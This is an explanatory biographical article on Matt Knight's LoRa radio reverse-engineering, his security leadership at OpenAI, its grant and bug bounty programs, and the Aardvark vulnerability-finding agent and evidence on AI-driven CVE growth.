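# Matt Knight's tenure as OpenAI's head of security

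## Who is Matt Knight, and what did he work on before OpenAI?

Matt Knight is a wireless and hardware security researcher who joined OpenAI in 2020 and ran its security organisation. He later became vice president of security products, the title Fordham University's *Fireside Chat* used to introduce him. He left in January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026). His job was to protect OpenAI's models, which were an obvious target for thieves and foreign governments.

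For most of that time his title was head of security, and the job also covered IT and privacy. Some biographies call him chief information security officer (CISO), the title many companies give to the executive responsible for protecting their systems and data. An AI company has to protect its model weights in particular. These are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Attackers get in through vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that they can use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about or haven't fixed. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a test environment.

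### A start in radio

Knight has an engineering degree from Dartmouth College, with a concentration in electrical engineering. His first job was writing embedded software for wireless networks, and he told OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), a podcast on open-source security, that he got into security "accidentally". He needed a spectrum analyser, an expensive lab instrument that shows which frequencies carry a signal, to debug a system he was working on. So he built one from cheap hardware and GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for software-defined radio. A software-defined radio processes signals in software, so its owner can program it to receive or send many kinds of signal.

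The same kit could also transmit, and when Knight recorded a signal and played it back, many devices accepted the copy as genuine, which he said "really freaked me out". He started doing security research on nights and weekends, then made a career of it. He worked as a hardware and wireless security consultant, and by 2016 he was at Bastille Networks, looking for vulnerabilities in the radio links of connected devices, according to the biography for his talk *Decoding the LoRa PHY* (2016).

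### The LoRa analysis

That talk was about his best-documented research. LoRa is a radio system for small battery-powered devices that need to send a little data over several miles and run for years. It uses frequencies that need no licence, so anyone can set up a network. The lowest layer of any wireless protocol is the physical layer, or PHY, which turns bits into radio signals and back. LoRaWAN, the networking layer that sits on top of LoRa, was public, but Semtech, the chip company that developed LoRa, kept the PHY secret.

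Knight heard about LoRa in December 2015 and scanned for its signal around New York and Boston without success, as he recounts in *Reverse Engineering the LoRa PHY* (2016). He then saw a coverage map in a marketing video from Senet, a network operator, which suggested that equipment was running in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. He drove there with a software-defined radio and made his first recordings of the signal.

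For the analysis, he needed to know what the transmitter was sending. He used a commercial USB LoRa module from Microchip and switched off its networking layer so that it would send exactly the bytes he chose, with no addresses or sequence numbers added.

#### Reading the symbols

LoRa sends data as chirps, tones that sweep steadily up or down in frequency. Each chirp in the body of a message is one symbol and sweeps upwards across the whole channel. The transmitter encodes a value by choosing the sweep's starting frequency. When the tone reaches the top of the channel, it wraps round to the bottom and carries on. A setting called the spreading factor (SF) fixes the number of bits in each symbol, so there are 2^SF possible starting frequencies. A symbol lasts 2^SF/BW seconds, where BW is the channel's bandwidth in hertz, as Rösler, Zubow and Dressler explain in *Open-Source LoRa PHY for Medium-Range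 IoT*.

At spreading factor 8 on a 125 kHz channel, LoRa has 256 possible symbols, and each lasts 256/125,000 seconds, or 2.048 milliseconds. That makes about 488 symbols a second and, at 8 bits each, 3,906 raw bits a second. At LoRa's 4/8 code rate, half of those bits are used for error correction, which leaves about 1,953 bits of data a second. Spreading factor 9 doubles the length of a symbol but adds only one bit to it, so the raw rate falls to about 2,197 bits a second. In exchange, the receiver can pick the signal out of more noise.

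Knight's receiver finds the starting frequency by multiplying the recording by a locally generated chirp that sweeps the opposite way. If the incoming chirp is exp(2πi(f₀t + kt²/2)), where f₀ is the starting frequency and k is the sweep rate, multiplying by exp(−2πi·kt²/2) cancels the t² term and leaves exp(2πi·f₀t), a steady tone at f₀. The wrap-around doesn't affect this, because it is a jump of exactly one bandwidth, and frequencies that far apart produce identical samples when the sampling rate equals the bandwidth. A fast Fourier transform, which measures a signal's energy at each frequency, then puts nearly all the energy into one of 256 bins, spaced about 488 Hz apart. The number of the strongest bin gives the symbol.

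The receiver also has to know where each symbol begins. A LoRa packet opens with a run of identical upward chirps, which all show up in the same bin, followed by two and a quarter downward chirps that mark the start of the data. In Knight's early trial runs, the receiver's timing was off, so the energy of one symbol fell across two successive transforms. He worked around this by overlapping the transforms while the receiver looked for the downward chirps. Afterwards he went back to one transform per symbol, because overlapping takes more computation. He also used the opening chirps as a zero point, subtracting their bin number from every later reading, modulo 256.

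#### Undoing the encoding

Knight wrote that this half of the job was not too difficult. The symbols still had to be decoded to recover the message, because a LoRa transmitter first processes the data in four ways to help it survive interference. Semtech had published some information about all four.

| Stage, in the order Knight undid them | What it is for | What Semtech had published |
| --- | --- | --- |
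| Gray indexing | Neighbouring symbols differ in a single bit, so a reading that is one bin off damages only one bit | The name, in a patent application, without making clear which way the conversion ran |
| Whitening | Combining the data with a fixed, random-looking string of bits keeps the signal changing, which helps a receiver keep time | Three algorithms, in an application note |
| Interleaving | Scattering the bits of each codeword means that a burst of interference hits one bit in many codewords, which is repairable | A formula, in the patent application |
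| Hamming coding | One to four extra bits for every four bits of data allow a receiver to detect or repair errors | Indications that LoRa used it |

He built a decoder that followed these descriptions exactly and sent it a known message. The output looked nothing like the message. He checked each component and tried every combination of the published algorithms, but the output was still wrong. At least one description was incorrect, and he could not tell which because the decoder ran four stages in sequence.

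Knight got past this problem by using a property of the Hamming code. The 4/8 version turns each group of four data bits into an eight-bit codeword. Fourteen of the sixteen possible codewords contain four ones and four zeros, but 0000 becomes 00000000 and 1111 becomes 11111111. If a message is all zeros, the Hamming stage produces only zeros, and reordering them in the interleaver changes nothing. This eliminated two unknowns, regardless of how the interleaver ordered the bits. Knight assumed, correctly as it turned out, that LoRa used a Hamming code and that its interleaver only reordered bits.

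With only Gray indexing and whitening left, Knight tested the three published whitening algorithms against three readings of "Gray indexing" (the standard conversion, its inverse, or none at all). None of the nine combinations came close, even when he allowed for some wrong bits, so he set out to get the whitening string from the transmitter instead. Whitening XORs the data with a string of bits, flipping each data bit where the string has a one. A transmitter fed with zeros therefore broadcasts the string itself, altered only by the Gray indexing. Knight recorded this broadcast, made a version for each of the three readings, and used each version to decode a message of all ones. Only one worked, which gave him both the whitening string and the direction of the Gray indexing. The transmitter applies the inverse Gray conversion, and the receiver undoes it with the standard one.

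Rösler and colleagues put whitening at the start of the encoder, before the Hamming coding, whereas Knight followed the patent and put it after the interleaver. His method works either way because Hamming coding and interleaving are both linear, so XORing two messages and encoding the result gives the XOR of their separate encodings. XORing in a fixed string before those stages is therefore equivalent to XORing in a different fixed string after them, and Knight measured the second string. That string depends on the spreading factor and code rate, so a string measured at one setting can't be reused directly at another.

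The interleaver formula in the patent was wrong too. To find the real one, Knight sent messages of eight four-bit groups, seven 0000 and one 1111, moving the 1111 one place at a time. Each message contained one codeword of eight ones, and the rest were zeros, so he could see where that codeword's bits ended up. They lay along diagonals, as the patent had suggested, but with arbitrary offsets and the most significant bits swapped.

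This told him which bits belonged to which codeword, but not their order within it. To find the order, he sent the four bytes 0xDEADBEEF, whose eight four-bit groups are mostly different from one another. At spreading factor 8 and code rate 4/8, those bytes fill exactly eight symbols, which take about 16 milliseconds to transmit. After he reversed the bit order, six of the eight groups matched what he had sent. He compared the remaining bits with a standard Hamming table and found that LoRa swaps two of the parity bits. After correcting for the swap, he used the Hamming code to fix one wrong bit in each of four codewords and recovered the whole message.

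#### gr-lora and its limits

Knight released the result as gr-lora, an open-source module for GNU Radio that can both receive and transmit. *Decoding LoRa* (2016), a conference paper he wrote with his Bastille colleague Balint Seeber, acknowledges that the first version handled only spreading factor 8 and code rate 4/8. That version also could not read the packet header or verify checksums. Knight's transmitter always sent a header, so he could not replace the header with zeros and read off the part of the whitening string that covered it. The rest of the string was unreliable because he had recovered it over the air by taking the most common bit patterns. *Decoding LoRa* calls this method "lossy and error-prone" and recommends repeating the measurement through a cable with more samples. The method may explain the four wrong bits in the 0xDEADBEEF test, which Knight had attributed to either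 interference or an inexact string.

Other people were trying to do the same thing. Knight credits an earlier partial decoder and a wiki page, but neither was enough to decode his New Hampshire recordings. Two more implementations appeared after he first published. According to Knight and Seeber, one used the incorrect algorithms from Semtech's documents, and they could not get the other to decode messages.

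Rösler and colleagues call gr-lora the first open-source GNU Radio implementation of a LoRa receiver and say that it revealed the core structure of the protocol. Another group independently confirmed the findings. The early software receivers were less robust than Semtech's own chips, and catching up took years. One team added correction for small frequency differences between transmitter and receiver, and another got reliable decoding at spreading factors 11 and 12, where every earlier implementation had failed in tests. Rösler and colleagues added support for spreading factors 5 and 6, which Semtech introduced with a later chip.

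Knight's gr-lora tool let researchers capture LoRa packets and inject new ones, but his work did not break LoRa's security. In *Decoding the LoRa PHY (33c3)*, his recorded talk at the 33C3 hacker conference in December 2016, he told the audience they would see no zero-days and pointed out that LoRaWAN has its own encryption, with separate keys for the network and the application. He justified the work by arguing that the standard tools for inspecting Wi-Fi traffic exist only because somebody once looked below the layer they had access to, and that new kinds of network would need the same kind of work.

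### Other wireless work

At Bastille, Knight also gave talks with Marc Newlin, who had discovered MouseJack, a set of vulnerabilities in wireless mice and keyboards. Knight and Newlin's *Radio Exploitation 101* was for people who already knew how to attack ordinary computer networks and wanted to apply those skills to radio. Their tutorial *So You Want to Hack Radios* came with GNU Radio templates for beginners.

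By March 2018 he was working independently and as a researcher at River Loop Security, an embedded systems consultancy, where he led the radio practice. He and Ryan Speers, one of its founders, worked on fuzzing, which means sending a system malformed or unexpected inputs to see what breaks. They introduced TumbleRF, a framework for fuzzing radio protocols, in *Unified RF Fuzzing Under a Common API* (2018). River Loop Security's *DEF CON 26* describes their later addition, Orthrus, a cheap 2.4 GHz radio that lets a tester alter signals at the physical layer. Around the same time, Knight held a defensive job closer to his next one, as a senior security engineer at Cruise Automation, where he worked on securing self-driving cars and the infrastructure behind them, according to his biography for his and Speers's *Designing and Applying Extensible RF Fuzzing Tools to Expose PHY Layer Vulnerabilities*.

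### Agitator and the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

Before OpenAI, Knight also co-founded Agitator LLC. Black Hat's speaker biography, *Matthew Knight* (2024), calls it a cybersecurity research and development startup, and a National Cryptologic Foundation biography says it also did radio research. If The Org's career profile, *Marc Newlin*, is right, Newlin was another co-founder, from 2018.

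Agitator's only well-documented project is its entry in the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a three-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Regulators traditionally assign each user a fixed band of radio spectrum by hand, which leaves capacity idle whenever that user isn't transmitting. DARPA wanted to know whether radios could use spectrum more efficiently by coordinating with each other from moment to moment, without human help. Some teams wrote rules for every situation they could think of, and others used machine learning.

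The teams competed on Colosseum, a test bed that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed and hosted in Maryland (Freeman, Plummer and colleagues, *Software Project Management for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Spectrum Collaboration*, 2024). It had 256 software-defined radio units and could emulate interactions among hundreds of wireless devices, so every team faced the same conditions.

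In the first preliminary round, in December 2017, 19 teams played 475 matches with no human control, and the top ten each won $750,000 (DARPA, 2017). Agitator was not among the ten. It may not have existed yet, as DARPA was accepting new teams until April 2018.

The second round was harder, with five networks sharing the spectrum instead of three. Each team's radios first ran in a fixed slice of 5 MHz to set a baseline. Then the boundaries were removed, and a team won if it beat its own baseline and made sure that the other four networks beat theirs, as Hill explains in *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (2018). Six teams did this on the day, and Agitator's was not on DARPA's (2018) published list. Four more teams won half-prizes soon afterwards, but DARPA's later summary does not name them.

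Agitator reached the final, appearing on DARPA's September 2019 list of ten finalists as "How Make Radio – Agitator LLC". DARPA listed Erebus, a three-person company set up for the contest, as a separate team, so the two were rivals. DARPA did not name the members of Agitator's team, and Knight's part in it is unconfirmed.

The final took place in Los Angeles in October 2019, and Colosseum was trucked across the country for it. One team was eliminated in each of five rounds, and the remaining five teams played a deciding round. GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize by a single point. Erebus finished in the top five but How Make Radio did not, according to DARPA's announcement of the winner (October 2019). DARPA's program manager said the competitors had fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the spectrum as existing methods could, RCR Wireless reported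 in *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. Knight joined OpenAI in 2020.

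## What did Knight run at OpenAI, and how did his role change?

Knight started at OpenAI in June 2020, as the company was launching an experimental API that let outside developers connect their software to GPT-3, its best language model at the time. He gave that date on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, transcribed in StationLM's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code* (2025). He ran security for about five years, then spent his last months at the company building security products.

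### The first security hire

Storyboard18 describes Knight as OpenAI's "first-ever security hire", and TelecomLive's *OpenAI VP Matt Knight resigns* suggests that the description came from his own resignation note. Two months later, the headline of Goldman's (2026) Fortune profile, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, gave the same distinction to Ari Herbert-Voss, who joined in 2019. In the article itself, Goldman calls him the first security *research* hire.

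Herbert-Voss was a doctoral student in machine learning at Harvard when OpenAI announced GPT-2. He thought the model would change the economics of running a hacking campaign, and he sent a couple of demonstrations to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy. Both were worried about misuse and asked him to do security research at OpenAI. He later left to start RunSybil, which sells an AI agent that tests companies' live systems by attacking them.

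Herbert-Voss came before Knight if research on misuse counts as security, but Knight seems to have been the first person OpenAI hired to protect the company itself.

### From head of security to CISO

Knight told OpenSSF in 2024 that he had been building the security, privacy and IT programs since he arrived. He spent most of his time on security engineering and on the systems OpenAI used to develop and deploy its models. His teams also did research and released some of their own tools. His colleagues Paul McMillan and Fotios Chantzis published automation software that OpenAI had built for its security work.

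In May 2024, *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024) listed Knight as head of security, an unusual title for the size of the job. His counterparts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both chief information security officers. That month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. Knight was one of the original members, alongside Altman and several senior researchers, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

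In September 2024, in a post about the departure of chief technology officer Mira Murati, Altman announced that Knight would become chief information security officer (CISO). The promotion probably changed his title more than his work. Business Today's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reacts as longtime CTO Mira Murati steps down* (2024) reported that he would "officially become" CISO, and CIO News' *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* quoted Altman as saying that Knight had "already served in this capacity for a long time".

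About three weeks later, on 15 October, Dane Stuckey announced that he was joining OpenAI from Palantir, a data analytics company with many government contracts. He had held senior security jobs there for more than ten years, including over six as CISO.

Reporters disagreed about what this meant for Knight:

- Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) said that the two men would share the CISO role, and McKay, in *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI*, also called Stuckey co-CISO.
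- SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* gave the title to Stuckey and reported that he would work alongside Knight, the head of security.
- heise's *From Palantir to OpenAI* said that Knight would remain head of security and that Stuckey would be responsible specifically for the security of AI models and systems.

Knight held the CISO title at some point. He said so on the podcast, and Fordham University lists him as both CISO and head of security. Neither source shows whether he kept the title after Stuckey arrived. "Co-CISO" may be the reporters' shorthand, since none quotes Stuckey or Altman using it. Either way, OpenAI had two senior security executives from October 2024, so Knight doesn't deserve all the credit or blame for what happened after that.

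### The Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program on 1 June 2023, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2023). The scheme paid outside researchers and companies to work on AI for cyber defence. The launch announcement doesn't name Knight, but he promoted the scheme on the OpenSSF podcast as "our cybersecurity grant program", and his program oversaw it, according to his National Cryptologic Foundation biography. He therefore headed the department responsible, but these sources don't establish that he designed the scheme or chose the winners.

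OpenAI set aside $1 million to give out in increments of $10,000, as API credits, cash or an equivalent. Knight later described the offer as $1 million in cash plus API credits, which would be more generous than the original terms.

The program had two practical aims. OpenAI wanted defenders to benefit from advanced AI "first and most", and it wanted ways to measure how good models were at security work. It suggested 16 kinds of project, including:

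- sorting security incidents automatically
- finding and patching vulnerabilities
- building decoy systems to trap attackers
- moving code into memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of bug

OpenAI favoured practical tools and applicants with a clear plan for sharing their work. It would not fund offensive projects, meaning tools for breaking into systems. Knight told OpenSSF that he would love to fund work on confidential computing for GPUs, the chips that run AI models. This technique protects data during processing, even from the machine's operators.

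The program had received more than 600 applications by June 2024, when OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) described eight of the projects it had funded.

| Recipient | Project |
| --- | --- |
| Wagner Lab, UC Berkeley | Defending language models against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read |
| Coguard | Using AI to find badly configured software, because existing tools rely on outdated rules |
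| Mithril Security | Running models in sealed-off hardware, so that even the AI provider's administrators can't see users' data |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Training students, journalists and investigators, including people who investigate atrocities, to use language models |
| Breuer Lab, Dartmouth | Stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data, without making the model less accurate or slower to train |
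| Boston University | Making language models better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities in code |
| UC Santa Cruz | Building agents that respond to network intruders on their own, and comparing general-purpose models with ones trained by trial and error |
| MIT CSAIL | Automating red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test its defences, and trying agents on hacking exercises |

The Berkeley, Mithril and Dartmouth projects aimed to protect AI systems, while most of the others used AI to protect something else. The MIT project came close to the offensive work that OpenAI had ruled out, although red-teaming is a normal part of defence.

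OpenAI pointed to finished work from two of the eight. Mithril had released its code and a white paper, and Bernadett-Shapiro had produced a workshop and a starter kit. For the other six, OpenAI described aims or continuing work. It gave no evidence that any of the eight had made an organisation harder to attack, though that would have been a lot to expect after one year.

OpenAI also gave many security professionals free ChatGPT Plus accounts. In June 2024 it said it would offer the business versions too, beginning with Uganda's research and education network.

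By March 2025 the program had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). That is an acceptance rate of under 3%. OpenAI didn't say in either update how much it had spent. If the fund was still $1 million, the grants averaged at most about $36,000 each.

The March update invited proposals on a wider range of subjects, with new priorities that included protecting AI agents from attack and detecting advanced persistent threats, skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. OpenAI also introduced microgrants, small awards of API credits for trying out an idea quickly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, an undated form, mentions "thousands of applications in previous rounds", so interest probably kept growing.

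### The bug bounty program

On 11 April 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty program to pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Its partner was Bugcrowd, a company that manages submissions and payments. OpenAI offered $200 for minor findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023).

*OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that participants in the program found 14 flaws within 24 hours. Entrepreneur reported that, soon after the launch, OpenAI had paid an average of $1,054 for 23 vulnerabilities, or about $24,000 in total. Payments depended on severity, so the low average suggests most early finds were fairly minor.

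The bounty covered security problems in the software around the model, such as login flaws, data leaks and outputs that crashed the browser application. It excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its safety rules forbid. The payouts are therefore weak evidence of how hard it was to get such output from ChatGPT.

In March 2025 OpenAI raised the top reward to $100,000, five times the original maximum, and added temporary bonuses for certain kinds of reports. The $100,000 was for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", and OpenAI didn't say whether anyone had earned it.

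OpenAI started two more programs after Knight left. In March 2026 it added a separate Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) for problems that could cause harm without being conventional vulnerabilities, such as a prompt injection that takes over a user's agent at least half the time. That program also excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them privately. In July it doubled the reward for a jailbreak that defeats all of its biology safeguards tests to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

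Knight's personal role in the bug bounty is unclear. He ran security when it began, so it probably belonged to his department, but OpenAI announced it under the company's name. His National Cryptologic Foundation biography mentions the grants but not the bounty.

### The move to products and the resignation

In 2025 Knight moved from running security to being vice president of security products and research. He said on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast that he had spent five years in the earlier role, which puts the move around the middle of the year. His new job was to apply AI to unsolved security problems, and its main product was Aardvark, OpenAI's agent for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He said Aardvark had started as a research project about a year before the podcast came out in December 2025, which means he was already working on it while he ran security.

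Knight announced his resignation on 26 January 2026 by posting his note to the company on X. Storyboard18 and TelecomLive both called him vice president and CISO, but he had said in December that he was no longer CISO.

In the note, he wrote that he and his colleagues had "built a security program that now protects a global platform". He said the timing felt right because Aardvark had launched, and that he expected the product and the security organisation to keep growing under new leaders. Storyboard18 reported that Altman thanked him in a public reply, calling the security team Knight had built world-class and his role at OpenAI foundational.

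Knight's explanation is the only one on record, and it is plausible, though Aardvark was still at an early stage. Less than seven weeks before he resigned, he said on the podcast that it was in private beta, a limited test with selected users. He also hoped to do "something really big" with it for open-source software but hadn't worked out what.

He said he was looking forward to exploring new ideas and opportunities. The reports of his resignation don't mention a new employer, and there seems to be no public account of his work since.

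OpenAI has hired other people to lead its work on cyber defence. In June 2026 Clint Gibler, who writes the security newsletter tl;dr sec, announced that he had left the code-scanning company Semgrep to lead OpenAI's "Cyber efforts". Mike Aiello, a former CISO of Goldman Sachs, joined with him. Their work probably overlaps with Knight's last job, but it isn't clear whether either directly replaced him.

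## What did Knight argue about AI and cyber defence, and does the evidence support it?

Knight argued that AI would help defenders more than attackers. Models would first take routine work off security teams, then do work that no team had the time or skill for, and they would bring expert help to projects that couldn't afford it. He was right that AI would become good at finding software flaws, and by 2026 it was finding huge numbers of them. It is much less clear that software has become safer, because people still have to check the findings, fix the flaws and install the fixes.

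### Routine work first

Knight told OpenSSF in 2024 that AI could help security staff "where they're constrained". A team may lack the expertise to spot a problem, may find it too late, or may have more code and logs than it can read.

When Knight joined OpenAI, he hoped to automate much of its security work with GPT-3. On the Andreessen Horowitz podcast in December 2025, he said he had managed to automate "nothing". GPT-3 could take in only a short text at a time, and when he gave it log lines to classify or buggy code, it failed or made something up.

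Knight changed his mind in summer 2022, when his team got access to a half-trained version of GPT-4 and tried it on two jobs. The first was reading logs of the commands people type on servers. The team asked the model to summarise the activity and decide whether a human should look at it. The model did not flag ordinary work, such as setting up a web server, but added some security tips. Then the team added suspicious commands, including one that opened a reverse shell, which makes a computer connect to an attacker and run the attacker's commands. The model recommended escalating those.

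The second job was reading more than 60,000 leaked chat messages that a criminal group had written in Russian shorthand. Knight didn't name the group on the podcast, but it was evidently Conti, a ransomware gang whose chats he had discussed at the RSA Conference in May 2024. GPT-4 identified the gang's targets, its key members and the systems it exploited. A Russian linguist on Knight's team had struggled with the slang, according to Pluralsight's *Improving cybersecurity with LLMs* (2024).

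Both stories are anecdotes. Knight gave no error rates, and he didn't say whether anyone checked the model's reading of the chats against a full translation. For the logs, the false-alarm rate matters a lot because real intrusions are rare. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real intrusion, even if it never missed one.

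At the same conference, Knight described four everyday uses of AI inside OpenAI, according to Pluralsight's *How OpenAI is using their own AI in house for cybersecurity* (2024).

| Task | What the model did | What people still did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering employees' questions | Sent each message to the right part of the security team | An engineer read the message, even if it had gone to the wrong place |
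| Writing up incidents | Turned a chat between two engineers into a first draft | Engineers corrected the draft |
| Chasing unsafe settings | Asked the employee, through a chatbot, whether the setting was intentional | An engineer picked up the ticket with the answer already attached |
| Sorting bug bounty reports | Compared each report with the program's rules to filter out spam | Engineers reviewed the filtered reports |

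These claims are modest and easy to believe, though Knight didn't say how many hours any of the four uses saved. The bug bounty filter seems the riskiest, since an engineer may never see a genuine report that the model rejects.

Knight openly warned that models invent things, including CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. He also said that they handled recordings of network traffic badly and that attackers could manipulate them with prompt injection.

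He was cautious about code as well. He told OpenSSF that language models had "historically underperformed" at finding vulnerabilities in source code, but he called the task a "massive opportunity" at RSA. The two statements are compatible. Conventional scanners don't account for a company's own rules, so they miss mistakes such as a program running with the wrong access permissions. A model that could use those rules might catch such mistakes.

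### From saving time to new work

By December 2025 Knight had gone further. He said he had first thought of GPT-4 as a way to make his team more efficient, but that newer models were doing things that had been "just previously impossible". Fordham University's notice for his 2025 talk named GPT-4o and o3 as the models that had become indispensable to security teams.

He also claimed that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every ten months, according to Techstrong TV's *Tracking Progress in AI for Cybersecurity* (2025). The talk's published summary doesn't say what he was measuring.

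Knight did not expect AI to put security engineers out of work. He said there were already too few of them, and he saw "no line of sight" to AI replacing them.

Knight most wanted to help open-source maintainers. His example was XZ Utils, a compression library used by major Linux systems and maintained by one developer. Someone posing as a helpful contributor became a co-maintainer and added a backdoor, which reached a pre-release version before an engineer noticed it. Knight asked what chance volunteers had against a foreign intelligence service, and said that models could give them "a fighting chance". He didn't say that Aardvark would have caught this backdoor.

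### How Aardvark works

Aardvark was Knight's attempt to put the argument into practice. He led the project, which he started with Dave Aitel, a security researcher who was already studying uses of language models in security. OpenAI lists Knight as one of eight contributors.

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent, built on GPT-5, that works in four steps:

1. It reads the whole codebase and writes a threat model, which sets out what the software needs to protect and how its design does so.
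2. It checks each new commit, or saved change to the code, against the codebase and the threat model. When a customer first connects a project, it also goes through the project's history.
3. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an environment cut off from everything else.
4. It attaches a patch written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after scanning the patch for new flaws. A person reviews the patch and decides whether to use it.

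The third step is meant to reduce false alarms. If a suspected memory error crashes the program in the sandbox, the error is real. A failed attempt to trigger the crash doesn't rule the error out, because the flaw may need a set-up that the sandbox lacks.

Aardvark works differently from most older automated tools. A fuzzer, for example, may produce thousands of crashes, and a researcher then has to work out what caused each one. Aardvark reads the code, identifies a possible bug, and writes tests to check whether it is real. Knight said this let it explain a bug in terms of the developer's own code, and that OpenAI's developers liked the explanations so much that they asked for more findings.

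### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's headline result was that Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in "golden" repositories, which are codebases set aside for testing. Testing this way makes sense because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities ordinary code contains, so the share a tool has found can't be calculated.

That share is called recall, and it leaves out false alarms. Precision, the share of a tool's reports that are correct, accounts for them. If a tool finds 92 of the 100 real flaws in a test, its recall is 92% no matter how many false alarms it raises. With 8 false alarms, its precision is also 92%. With 908, its precision is 9.2%, and an engineer has to read about eleven reports to find one real flaw.

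OpenAI did not publish a precision figure or say how many repositories it used, how it chose them, or how a rival tool performed on them. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, and GPT-5's training data may have included the known ones. The result is decent evidence that Aardvark could find many kinds of flaw, but OpenAI went too far in saying that it demonstrated "real-world effectiveness".

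Real projects provide a better test, and by the launch Aardvark's findings in open-source software had received ten CVEs. Knight's favourite was a memory corruption bug in OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote servers. Memory corruption means that a program overwrites memory it shouldn't touch, which can crash it or let an attacker take control. Experts have examined OpenSSH for decades, so finding such a bug there is impressive. Knight said that OpenAI reported the bug, and that it received a CVE and was fixed.

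Knight didn't say how serious it was. The podcast's opening montage makes it sound catastrophic by following the OpenSSH clip with a remark about backdooring "half the internet", which is about XZ Utils in the full conversation.

A bug in a famous program can be minor. In March 2026, an Anthropic model found a different memory error in OpenSSH's file-transfer client and rated it critical. The security firm that reviewed the finding confirmed the bug but rated its severity low, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-T6EKK5DB · openssh* (2026).

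### Codex Security and Daybreak

OpenAI changed Aardvark's name to Codex Security on 6 March 2026, about six weeks after Knight resigned, and began offering it to paying ChatGPT customers as a research preview. OpenAI said that in the previous 30 days the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits for outside testers and reported 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones.

That is about one serious finding for every 106 commits. OpenAI cited the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the tool kept noise down, but a tool that reports few critical findings can still be wrong about them. OpenAI also said that false positive rates had fallen by more than half during the beta. It did not give a starting rate, so the drop could have been from 80% to under 40% or from 10% to under 5%.

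The CVE count had reached 14. OpenAI named OpenSSH among the projects where it had reported critical vulnerabilities, but none of the examples in its appendix is an OpenSSH bug.

Codex Security then became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's larger programme for giving defenders access to its cyber models. Clint Gibler and Mike Aiello joined in June to lead the company's cyber work. In August OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors, as CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

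Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, is the closest match to what Knight had hoped to do for open source. Its first participants included cURL, Python and the Go programming language, according to The Hacker News (2026). Human experts check the models' findings and help prepare patches, and each project's maintainers decide what to accept. Knight's plans for open source were still vague shortly before he left, so he may have had little to do with the final design.

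### More flaws found, and a queue for fixes

The number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025. The 2026 count also exceeded at least one forecast, in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

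VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI with "a majority of what we're seeing". APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) identifies three other causes: organisations clearing old backlogs, more reporting through GitHub, and the growing amount of software in the world. Still, the rise in CVEs strongly supports Knight's claim that models could find flaws that people had missed. It is weak evidence about Aardvark in particular, whose 14 CVEs are a tiny part of the total.

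Fixing has not kept up. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives these totals for Patch the Planet across 65 projects:

| Stage | Number | Share of issues found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issues found | 1,885 | 100% |
| Patches produced | 661 | 35% |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 458 | 24% |

Only about a quarter of this program's findings have led to an accepted fix, even though it has expert staff and $17 million in support, far more help than most projects have. Some of the other 1,427 issues may turn out to be false alarms, and others may be waiting for review.

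Miller's *OpenSSH 10.5 released* (2026) says that many AI reports sent to OpenSSH's developers turn out to have no security impact under realistic conditions. The developers still welcome the reports, especially when a person has checked them and proposed a fix. The low-severity bug that Anthropic's model found took 43 days to reach them, and they released a patch 22 days later.

A company that controls its own code can fix flaws faster. According to an OpenAI playbook, the payments company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, using agents to find and patch the flaws and people to review the changes. That is one company's success story, but it suggests that the queue is partly a staffing problem, as Knight had argued, and that AI can shorten it when someone is available to approve the fixes.

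### Attackers can use it too

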